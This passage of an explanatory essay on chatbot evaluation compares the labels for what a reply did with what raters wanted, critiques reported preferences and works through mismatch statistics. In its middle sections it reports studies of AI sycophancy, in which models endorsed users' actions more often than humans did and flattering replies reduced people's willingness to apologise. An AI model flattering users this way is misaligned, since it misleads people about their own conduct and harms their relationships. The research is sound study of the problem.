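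Finally, people may want one thing from a chatbot by default and another when they ask for it. One PRISM participant wanted brief replies from a model that "expands only when prompted". If such a person asks for detail and gets a long reply, the preferred label should be "gave a detailed answer", even though they usually prefer short ones. A developer who pooled these labels without noting the request might conclude that users want long replies. The simplest solution is to ask what the rater wanted in this conversation and record separately whether the user had requested it. To set a default, the developer would also need to ask what the chatbot should do when nobody has stated a preference.

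### Cost and behaviours missing from the list

Two labels take longer to collect than one verdict, and raters need training in the categories. Glaese and colleagues did not usually have people check conversations against the full set of rules. When they did so for a special comparison, they limited each rater to five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue.

A model trained to predict violations of each rule did better than one trained only to predict whether a conversation was harmful. With all the training data, the first scored 0.85 and the second 0.77, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With half the data, the first still scored 0.81. It therefore needed fewer conversations, but not necessarily less labour, because each conversation had to be judged on every rule.

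A cheaper approach is to have a model label what the chatbot did and ask people only what they wanted. Whether this works depends on the behaviour. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Gemini 3 Flash labelled most of the data, and the authors checked its labels against their own. It found about 80% of the turns in which the chatbot drew the user out with questions, but only about a third of those in which the chatbot pushed back or referred the user elsewhere. A developer who relied on those labels would badly underestimate pushback, including any that users hadn't wanted. Switching labelling models also changed three to five times as many labels as giving the same model four times as much of the conversation to read.

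Developers can also collect both labels for a sample of replies and use ordinary comparisons for the rest. This seems the most practical answer to the objection about cost. A sample of a few hundred is enough to find a common mismatch but could easily miss a rare one.

The other main objection is that any list will leave things out, such as the OpenAI models' repeated mentions of goblins. One reply is to add a box for everything else. *HarmThoughts* (2026) let people labelling sentences from models' written reasoning choose "Other" and briefly explain why. PRISM's survey had a similar box, and 332 people used it. One of them wanted a model that would help them word questions they were struggling to ask. This is close to wanting clarifying questions, which had no entry of their own on the list. The comments also contained opposite wishes, such as a model that "is human-like" and one that "doesn't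 pretend to be human".

A broad question can catch some of what specific questions miss. When raters tried to make Sparrow's predecessor say anything harmful at all, at least 19 of 566 conversations (about 3%) contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. That share is modest but enough to justify keeping a general question alongside the specific ones. Asking raters for an overall preference can also reveal gaps. If they keep rejecting replies whose two labels match, the list of specific questions is probably missing something.

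Neither remedy helps with faults that appear only across many replies. Glaese and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that never says anything demeaning about women in science but rarely mentions a woman when someone asks about notable scientists. A satisfied rater could record a match for each reply. To find the pattern, someone has to count who gets mentioned across many conversations.

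## The case against treating reported wishes as the standard

One reason to doubt a satisfied rater is that some faults don't show in any single reply. Critics of reported wishes go further and argue that people often have no wish until someone asks for one, that getting what they want may not help them, and that the standard for a good assistant should come from its role, not from anyone's wishes.

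### Wishes made up on the spot

People answer questions even when they have no opinion. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that the answers were often only weakly related. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this finding to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train chatbots. They call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference reflects real considerations, but the person forms it when asked, from whatever comes to mind. For instance, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

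A single answer doesn't show whether the rater has a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues write a rater's real preference about an item as 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means that the rater has none. Raters with no preference still enter a 0 or a 1 on the form. A rater who has never thought about clarifying questions might have ticked a different preferred label for the Annie reply if the form hadn't just reminded them that there are three films.

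Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. In 136 pairs from PRISM, someone gave nearly identical prompts scores at least 15 points apart. However, more than half of those pairs involved different replies, which may well deserve different scores. The strictest test left 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to the same model's identical reply to the same prompt. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

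Of those 44 cases, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected the cases because the scores differed, so these numbers don't show how often people are inconsistent. PluriHarms gives a better idea, using three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

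To see whether this matters once many people's scores are combined, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's scores

Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme does. If someone's scores for privacy prompts have a variance of 200, and random sets of their scores have an average variance of 400, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that their scores within the theme vary about as much as their scores for randomly chosen prompts.

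They then split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The abstract mistakenly describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

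The other headline result from Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. They report in an appendix that 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the consistent half of raters and 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts. Even that figure probably overstates the effect of inconsistency, because some close verdicts would also flip if half the raters were dropped at random.

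A more serious problem is that the ratio may penalise careful raters. A self-harm theme could include one request for a helpline and another for dangerous instructions. A rater who scores the first at 5 and the second at 95 has high variance, while one who gives both 90 looks consistent. So it isn't clear that the inconsistent half had weaker preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering them out would improve a reward model.

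People who collect preferred labels can also point out that neither dataset contains any. PRISM's scores are closer to overall preferences, so their instability counts at least as much against asking a single question. Choosing a category avoids the noise that comes from people using a 100-point scale differently from day to day. One person may also consistently read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Repeating the question can't detect this difference, but named categories should reduce it, because a label like "asked a clarifying question" leaves less room for interpretation.

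A wish can have value even if the rater formed it a moment ago. A rater who learns from the Annie conversation that there are several films, and then decides that the chatbot should have checked, has a good reason for the label. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences carry some information. They regard picking one reply over another in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that can be worth training on. They object to the assumption that every answer is equally meaningful. Offering a "no preference" option and asking some questions twice both help with this problem. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would cost $250.

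People may also have real preferences but misunderstand the reasons for them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which email they would rather have AI help them draft. The scenarios differed in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the importance of the sender and whether the email was routine. Afterwards, people ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered. Urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. But effort best predicted their 750 choices, with a correlation of 0.597 across the 16 scenarios, while the correlation for urgency was about zero.

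A rule that weighted the factors by people's own rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices. Equal weights did slightly better, at 58.9%, and weights based on behaviour reached 61.3%. These differences are small, and the behaviour-based weights may have done better partly because they were derived from people's choices. Urgency may also still have mattered. People seemed keener on help with urgent emails when the emails were routine than when they were unusual, so opposite effects could have cancelled out, although this pattern wasn't statistically significant.

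The study by Lai and colleagues is a stronger argument against asking people to explain their wishes in general than against asking what they wanted in a particular case. The researchers treat people's choices about particular emails as correct and their general explanations as mistaken, and a rater's preferred label is also a choice about a particular case.

### What people prefer and what helps them

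Stable wishes can still be poor guides to what helps people. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested this with Planorama, a website where 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Each question had two plans. Before starting, users picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. The site then gave them one of the two at random, along with a calculator or a web search and 180 seconds to answer. Users made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

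Some users are simply better at maths or trivia, so raw success rates could make a plan look good because skilled people happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the chance that a user answers correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. If θ is 0 and γ is 1, the user has a 73% chance of success with a plan whose difficulty is −1 and a 27% chance with one whose difficulty is 1. Both plans are for the same question, so the one with the lower difficulty is more helpful. The full model also accounts for how long correct answers took.

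The plan that most users preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, barely better than chance. Six reward models were only slightly more accurate, at 51% to 60%. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the helpfulness estimates are uncertain, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. But users also did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked, which is hard to explain if they knew what would help them.

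Users tended to favour shorter plans, and some flaws were almost impossible to spot in advance. One question asked for the origin of the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but the search led to an irrelevant page when someone tried it. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who used it got the answer right.

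One response to that example is to ask people after they have used the chatbot's help. Planorama's users were making forecasts, but raters can give a preferred label once they have seen how things turned out. However, many labelling jobs end before anyone acts on the chatbot's answer.

Both options in Planorama were also plans, so they would have had the same label, "gave a plan", on a list of behaviour categories, and a user who wanted a plan would have recorded a match with either. The results therefore show that people are bad at picking the better of two replies of the same kind. This is a problem for overall preferences, but it leaves open whether people know they would be better off with a plan than with a bare answer. There is some reason to doubt that they do. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, people felt better understood after answering clarifying questions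 but accepted more faulty replies.

Flattery is a harder case for the preferred label, because people may want the behaviour that harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

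After a supportive reply, participants felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Yet participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% better and were more likely to want to use the same source of advice again.

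The comparison exaggerates how much people prefer flattery, though, because there was no neutral chatbot. In the live chats, according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as justified and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The researchers had also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some users may have been right to give a low rating to a chatbot that condemned them regardless. This objection applies less to the imagined disputes, because the Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong.

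*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week study in which 1,364 people discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with no chatbot. People usually preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with the neutral one. The effect was small and was linked to feeling understood rather than feeling more certain.

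But people don't always want flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings with advice from a measurably sycophantic model. On average, the advice moved them away from their initial leanings, apparently because its useful information outweighed the flattery. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect, but participants did not prefer the more sycophantic advice. Perhaps flattery is more tempting when someone's own past conduct is in question, as it was in the live chats.

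In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants also often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which helps defenders of the preferred label. It suggests that many participants wanted an honest assessment and thought they had received one. If so, nothing was wrong with their wish, but they misjudged what the chatbot had done. The mismatch would have appeared if someone else had labelled the reply "took the user's side" and the user's preferred label had been "gave a balanced view". When flattery is a concern, it therefore makes sense to get the observed label from someone other than the person being flattered. This won't help with users who knowingly want a chatbot to take their side.

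### When a chatbot changes what people want

Mismatches can decrease because a developer changed the chatbot or because the chatbot changed its users' wishes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a measure based only on expressed preferences doesn't show which of these happened.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had preferred to talk to the AI. But a language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted to talk to an AI. People rated similar behaviour differently depending on what they had wanted, which is a reason to record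 what an AI did separately from what people wanted.

Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Most of the change in preference seems to have come from the human conversations. Based on group sizes in the paper, about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had chosen it at the start, as had about 62% of those assigned to a human. Support for AI therefore rose by about two percentage points after a chat with an AI and fell by about 17 after a chat with a human. These changes are approximate because the questions before and after were slightly different.

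A longer trial gives better evidence that AI itself can shift what people want. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

A changed wish isn't necessarily a worse one. People who talked to a stranger for five minutes found the listener less judgemental than they had expected, and those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Both groups had learned something, and a preferred label based on that experience may be better informed. But it is hard to tell learning from dependence. A developer could compare labels from regular users with labels from new users, whom the chatbot has had little chance to influence. If regular users recorded fewer mismatches for the same replies,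 then probably either wishes had changed or dissatisfied users had left, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the change was good for anyone.

### Whether a wish is the right kind of standard

Even a stable and well-informed wish might not settle how a chatbot should behave. If a user asks for a message to humiliate a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the user can sincerely record "refused" as the observed label and "wrote the message" as the preferred one. This counts as a mismatch, even though the colleague is never asked what the chatbot should have done.

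Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that cases like this reveal a mistake in how researchers define alignment. Researchers commonly define an aligned AI system as one that acts to satisfy a person's preferences, or the combined preferences of several people, as fully as possible. Supporters of this approach already recognise several difficulties, including antisocial preferences, changing preferences, and inferring preferences from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers must stop treating preferences as basic to solve them.

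"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that people's preferences draw on values, reasons and social norms, so a preference is evidence about those things but can't replace them. The paper proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. We already judge many people by the standards of their role. For example, a teacher who gives every pupil the mark they want is a bad teacher, even if the whole class is satisfied.

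For the Annie question, a role standard might require an assistant to ask which meaning the user intends, or to state its assumption, whenever the possible meanings have different answers. "Aileen Quinn" would then fail even if the rater was happy with it, and "Aileen Quinn in the 1982 film" would pass even if the rater had wanted a clarifying question. Developers would still compare the observed label with a second label, but that label would come from the standard instead of the rater.

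A role standard also offers a way to choose between one person's conflicting wishes. *Constructive Alignment* points out that preferences exist at several levels and that it is unclear which should count. A student may want the answer to a homework problem now and also want to pass an exam without help next month. A preferred label records whichever wish the form prompts the rater to think of. Someone designing a tutor role can decide that the exam matters more and have the chatbot give hints rather than the answer.

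Those who collect preferred labels can reply that somebody has to decide what the assistant's role involves. "What a good assistant would do" is at least as open to interpretation as "helpful", and people who want different things from a chatbot will probably disagree about its role too. If users are to help negotiate the standard, the developer needs to know what they want, and preferred labels are one way to find out.

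A developer that writes the standard, trains the chatbot to follow it and measures success against it can dismiss any complaint as a misguided wish. Users' labels provide an outside check on that power. Balepur and colleagues, despite their doubts about preferences, warn that optimising for helpfulness alone could be paternalistic, with chatbots giving people what is good for them rather than what they want.

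Role standards and reported wishes usually lead to the same verdict, because an assistant's role is largely to do what people ask. If a user wants a short answer and the chatbot writes an essay, the essay would also fail a sensible role standard. The verdicts differ mainly when a wish would harm other people or conflicts with the user's own longer-term aims. The argument for role standards is strongest where other people could be harmed. It is weaker for the student, since an adult may reasonably decide to take the answer and fail the exam.

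Asking raters what a good assistant should have done is useful, but it is a different question from asking what they wanted. The person who asked for the humiliating message might admit that a good assistant would have refused, yet still have wanted it to comply. A form can include both questions as long as nobody merges the answers.

### What would remain of the preferred label

Even if raters make up many of their wishes on the spot, their preferred labels would still be useful in conversations where they gave the same answer when asked again. If their answers kept changing, they probably had no strong wish, and a developer could choose the behaviour for other reasons, such as accuracy or speed. Reporting those conversations as mismatches would make the chatbot look worse than it is.

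If people's wishes are stable but often bad for them, a preferred label still helps to predict how they will react. A developer that makes its chatbot less sycophantic might see mismatches rise, and would want to know by how much before users start leaving. The developer would need another measure to find out whether the change had helped users, as Balepur and colleagues did by checking whether people answered correctly. That is much harder for advice about a quarrel with a friend, where there may be no agreed right answer and the consequences can take months to appear.

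Under a role standard, the preferred label would no longer determine whether a reply was right, but a cluster of mismatches would still be a reason to re-examine the standard. If 200 people wanted an answer to a medical question and a rule made the chatbot refuse, the rule may be too strict, or those people may have wanted something that no assistant should provide. The labels alone don't show which is true, so someone has to read the conversations. The developer would also still need the observed labels, since it can't tell whether a chatbot follows any standard without knowing what the chatbot did.

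## How a mismatch is calculated

Suppose raters label 100 replies to questions like the one about Annie, using only two categories, "answered" and "asked a clarifying question". Each rater gives a reply both labels. Counting the combinations in this invented example produces a table:

| Observed label | Wanted an answer | Wanted a question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 65 | 25 | 90 |
| Asked a question | 5 | 5 | 10 |
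| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The 65 welcome answers and 5 welcome questions are matches. The other 30 replies are mismatches, so the mismatch rate is 30%. More categories mean more rows and columns, but the calculation stays the same. If n_ij is the number of replies with observed label i and preferred label j, and N is the total number of replies, then for k categories

mismatch rate = 1 − (n₁₁ + n₂₂ + … + n_kk) / N

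A sample of 100 is small. If it is a random sample of the chatbot's replies, the 95% confidence interval for the mismatch rate runs from about 21% to 39%.

The mismatch rate doesn't show whether the chatbot did something too often or too rarely, so a developer also needs the net shortfall or excess for each behaviour. This is the difference between how many times raters wanted the behaviour and how many times the chatbot did it. Raters wanted 30 questions and the chatbot asked 10, a shortfall of 20 percentage points. It also gave more answers than raters wanted, an excess of 20 points.

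Another useful measure is the share of each observed behaviour that raters wanted replaced, which was 25 of the 90 answers (28%) and 5 of the 10 questions (50%). The chatbot asks too rarely, yet half of the questions it does ask are unwanted. If a developer simply made it ask more often, it could ask a lot of needless questions. The chatbot also has to get better at choosing when to ask. It asks in 17% of the conversations where raters wanted a question (5 of 30) and in 7% of those where they wanted an answer (5 of 70).

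The developer has to decide how to count raters who have no preference. If 10 of the 65 welcome answers came from such raters, counting them as matches keeps the mismatch rate at 30%, while leaving them out raises it to 33% (30 out of 90). Either choice is defensible as long as the developer reports it.

### Could the gap be chance?

McNemar's test checks whether the two totals for a category differ by more than chance would explain. It uses only the mismatches. With b missed questions and c needless ones,

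McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 5)² / (25 + 5) ≈ 13.3

If the chatbot's true rate of asking equalled the rate that raters wanted, each mismatch would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses split 25 to 5, or more unevenly, only about three times in 10,000, so the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. With fewer than about 25 mismatches, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer than relying on the statistic.

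McNemar's statistic doesn't measure how common mismatches are. It would also be 13.3 if raters had labelled 10,000 replies and recorded 9,970 matches. It is zero for a chatbot with 20 missed questions and 20 needless ones in 100 replies, even though the mismatch rate is 40%.

For more than two categories, the Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether the observed and preferred totals differ in any category. Bhapkar's test checks the same thing with more power, but it tends to report a difference where there is none slightly too often. Bowker's test compares the counts of opposite mismatches, such as "refused" where raters wanted an answer and "answered" where they wanted a refusal. All of these tests assume that the replies are independent. If one rater labels fifty replies, those labels are not independent, and the developer needs a version of the test that accounts for clusters.

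Cohen's kappa measures how far the matches exceed what chance would produce. Researchers usually calculate it between two raters, but here it compares behaviour with wishes. The chatbot answers 90% of the time and raters want an answer 70% of the time. If the two were unrelated, both labels would be "answered" in 63% of conversations (0.9 × 0.7) and "asked" in 3% (0.1 × 0.3), so 66% of replies would match by luck. The actual figure is 70%, which gives

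kappa = (0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.12

A kappa of 1 would mean that every reply matched, and 0 would mean that replies matched no more often than expected by chance. So this chatbot hardly adapts to what people want. A chatbot that never asked a question would have the same mismatch rate, since it would satisfy the 70 raters who wanted an answer, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled texts from 14 political science studies and measured their own agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though the three researchers agreed on more than 85% of the labels. Likewise, if almost everyone wants a direct answer and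 almost always gets one, kappa can be low despite very few mismatches, so it is best to publish the full table alongside kappa.

### Why totals are not enough

If the developer had kept only the totals, they would have seen that the chatbot answered 90 times and raters wanted 70 answers, a difference of 20 percentage points. This understates the 30% mismatch rate because the 5 needless questions cancel out 5 of the 25 missed ones.

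The totals do limit what the mismatch rate can be. It would be lowest if all 10 questions had gone to people who wanted one, leaving 20 people who wanted a question and didn't get it. It would be highest if all 10 had gone to people who wanted an answer, since all 30 people who wanted a question would then have missed out too, making 40 mismatches. If o is the share of replies that ask a question and w is the share where raters wanted one, the mismatch rate lies between

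|o − w| and the smaller of o + w and 2 − o − w

which here means between 20% and 40%. For a longer list of categories, the minimum is half the sum of all the shortfalls and excesses, ignoring their signs.

This matters when one group of people labels what the chatbot did in one random sample of conversations and another group labels what they wanted it to do in a different random sample, because no reply then has both labels. The developer can still estimate the shortfall of 20 points, and test it with an ordinary comparison of two independent percentages instead of McNemar's test. But the mismatch rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Assuming that behaviour and wishes are unrelated would narrow it to 34%, but the developer is trying to find out whether they are related.

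If both groups label the same replies, the developer can fill in the whole table, but it no longer compares two labels from the same person. Some apparent mismatches may arise because the groups understand "asked a clarifying question" differently, and a panel reading the conversation afterwards may not want what the original user wanted.

When a panel supplies the wishes, it is best to keep the spread of its answers. If the chatbot answered but 6 of 10 panel members wanted it to ask a question, there is a 60% chance that a randomly chosen member would have recorded a mismatch. Averaging these probabilities over all the replies estimates how often the chatbot would disappoint a panel member, provided that the members would agree on what each reply did. Taking the majority wish first can give a very different result. If, for every reply, 55% of the panel wanted what the chatbot did, the mismatch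 rate would be zero, even though the chatbot had failed to meet 45% of the individual wishes.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Raters sometimes tick the wrong box, and when a chatbot is doing well, most of those slips create false mismatches. Let e₁ be the probability that the observed label is wrong and e₂ the probability that the preferred label is wrong. With two categories, a reply that truly matches looks like a mismatch whenever exactly one of its labels is wrong. If the two errors are independent, the probability of that is

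q = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

With error rates of 5% and 10%, q is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 0.14. A perfect chatbot would therefore appear to have a mismatch rate of 14%.

Errors also hide some true mismatches. If exactly one label is wrong, a mismatch looks like a match, and if both are wrong, the labels still differ. So a true mismatch shows up as one with probability 1 − q. If m is the true mismatch rate, then

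apparent rate = m(1 − q) + (1 − m)q

and solving for m gives

m = (apparent rate − q) / (1 − 2q)

For the 100 replies, the corrected mismatch rate is (0.30 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.28), or about 22%, so rater error accounted for about a quarter of the apparent 30% gap.

Correcting the two totals separately for random errors reduces the net shortfall only slightly, from 20 points to 19.4. The corrected share of replies that asked a question is (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 5.6%, and the corrected share where raters wanted one is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 25%. The change is small because random errors in opposite directions largely cancel in the totals, although they add up in the mismatch rate.

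With a mismatch rate of 22.2% and a shortfall of 19.4 points, 20.8% of replies left out a question the rater wanted and only 1.4% asked one the rater did not want. The share of questions that raters wanted replaced falls from 50% to 25%, so much of the apparent problem with badly timed questions may be an artefact.

The correction also amplifies sampling error, which makes it unreliable for small cells. The confidence interval around 22% runs from roughly 10% to 35%, even if the developer knows the error rates exactly. If the table had 3 needless questions instead of 5, and 67 welcome answers instead of 65, the corrected number of needless questions would be negative.

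The formula assumes that errors in the two labels are independent. But a rater who misunderstands a conversation may get both labels wrong, and a rater whose preference affects how they read the reply will make errors that depend on whether they liked it. If every wrong observed label came with a wrong preferred label, q would be 5% and the corrected rate 28%. If the two errors never occurred together, q would be 15% and the corrected rate 21%. This range is fairly narrow, but both figures still depend on the assumption that errors are equally common for matches and mismatches.

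The formula also assumes that raters mistake questions for answers as often as they mistake answers for questions. But they may overlook a short question at the end of a long reply more often than they imagine one that isn't there, in which case the developer needs a separate error rate for each direction. With more than two categories, each of the two labels needs its own table, E₁ or E₂, that gives the probability of each recorded category for each true category. If T is the true table of counts and the errors are independent, the expected table is E₁ᵀTE₂, and the developer can estimate T by multiplying the recorded table by the inverse of E₁ᵀ on the left and the inverse of E₂ on the right. Five categories require 20 error rates for each label, which a small study is unlikely to estimate well.

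### Estimating the error rates

Asking the same rater to label some replies again is the simplest way to estimate an error rate. If each label is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the two attempts disagree with probability

d = 2e(1 − e), so e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

Disagreement on 9.5% of the repeated observed labels would imply an error rate of 5%, and disagreement on 18% of the repeated preferred labels would imply 10%. The estimate will be too low if raters remember their first answer or misunderstand a category the same way both times, and too high if their wishes have changed between the two answers.

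A second rater can check an observed label because both raters are describing the same reply. A preferred label records what one person wants from the chatbot, so two raters can give different labels without either making an error. Only repeated answers from the same person can show how reliable a preferred label is.

That is a problem for methods that estimate errors from many people's labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use an approach from the 1970s. They assume that each item has one true label and that each rater has a table of error rates. They estimate how likely each label is to be the true one, given the raters' error rates, then use those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

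In a hypothetical example, two raters who are right 60% of the time mark a reply as "answered", and a third who is right 90% of the time marks it as "asked". If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the chatbot asked are 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 4 to 1, so the third rater is probably right. But if the chatbot asks in only 10% of its replies, the odds drop to 4 to 9, and the other two are probably right.

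Huang and colleagues applied the method to overall preferences, where the possible labels were a win for either reply or a tie. In one dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the raters' estimated accuracy averaged 0.65. The share of ties rose to 29%, from 12% under ordinary pooling. The researchers attribute the increase to comparisons where raters had disagreed. Training on the new labels, with more weight on comparisons where reliable raters agreed, mostly improved results. One Llama model beat an older GPT-4 on 46.6% of a set of difficult requests, up from 43.7% with ordinary pooling. Some raters had very low accuracy scores only because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

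The approach works well for observed labels, but if applied to preferred labels, it would treat a person with unusual wishes as an inaccurate rater and give their wishes less weight. Huang and colleagues describe their "true preference" as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. Even so, a developer who wants to know how many people the chatbot disappoints needs to count the minority's answers at full weight.

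### Replies with no single correct label

Raters sometimes disagree about what a reply did without anyone being wrong. If a chatbot names Aileen Quinn and then asks which film the user meant, and the form has no combined category, a rater could reasonably choose "answered" or "asked". Adjusting for rater error rates can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because there is no single correct label.

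Clearer instructions can increase agreement between raters. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote more explicit rules for one labelling task, including guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had labelled the same texts before and written the new rules themselves, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. Most of the recent language models they tested also agreed with them more under the new rules. Two small older models did worse, so a cheap model may be unreliable for supplying the observed labels.

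Nakamura and colleagues propose handling the remaining ambiguity by reporting a range, calculated by counting every ambiguous item first as a 0 and then as a 1. Suppose 10 of the 100 replies are ambiguous, including 6 of the 30 recorded mismatches. The mismatch rate is 24% if all 10 count as matches and 34% if they all count as mismatches.

Someone has to decide which replies are ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues recommend flagging a reply when in doubt, because missing an ambiguous one can make the range too narrow, while flagging a clear one only makes it wider. To save labour, they suggest having several models label everything, treating disagreement between the models as a sign of ambiguity, and checking a random subset by hand. Their data give some support for using disagreement this way. On a scale from 0 (all the models agreed) to 0.5 (an even split), disagreement averaged about 0.08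 on texts where the three researchers had all agreed and about 0.25 on texts where they had not.

### Subtracting ratings on a scale

When a behaviour is a matter of degree, such as how detailed a reply is, a rater might score the reply from 1 to 7 and then score how detailed it should have been. The mismatch is the first score minus the second. A 3 followed by a 5 gives −2, meaning the reply was two points less detailed than the rater wanted.

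Averaging these gaps hides mismatches that cancel, just as comparing totals does. If half the raters wanted two points more detail and half wanted two points less, the average gap would be zero. The average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, would be two. Rating errors inflate the average size, so it would be above zero even for a chatbot that did exactly what each rater wanted.

Marketing researchers have argued for decades over whether such subtraction is sound. SERVQUAL, a questionnaire from the 1980s, contains 22 pairs of statements about service. In each pair, one statement describes what excellent companies do, such as keeping their promises about timing, and the other describes what a particular company does. The customer rates both, and the gap between the expectation and perception ratings measures service quality. The expectation rating describes an ideal company rather than what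 the customer wanted on that occasion, so it is closer to asking raters what a good assistant would have done than to asking for their preferred label.

In 1992, J. Joseph Cronin and Steven Taylor argued that customers' perceptions alone could be a better measure of quality, and their perceptions-only measure became known as SERVPERF. Fogarty, Catts and Forlin note in *Measuring service quality* that other critics said the differences could be unreliable, especially if expectations were very high. If nearly every customer rates their expectations 7 out of 7, subtracting expectations from perceptions takes almost the same number from everyone's score. The subtraction then adds little information, and any error in the expectation ratings ends up in the difference.

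How unreliable a difference is depends on how its two parts are related. Let r be the reliability of each rating, meaning the share of its variation that isn't error, and let c be the correlation between the ratings. If both ratings are equally reliable and equally spread out, and their errors are independent,

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If each rating has a reliability of 0.8 and the two ratings correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5, because subtraction removes much of what the ratings share but keeps their errors. If the ratings are uncorrelated, the reliability of the difference is also 0.8. A correlation of −0.43, like the one for power distance in the GLOBE survey, would raise it to 0.86.

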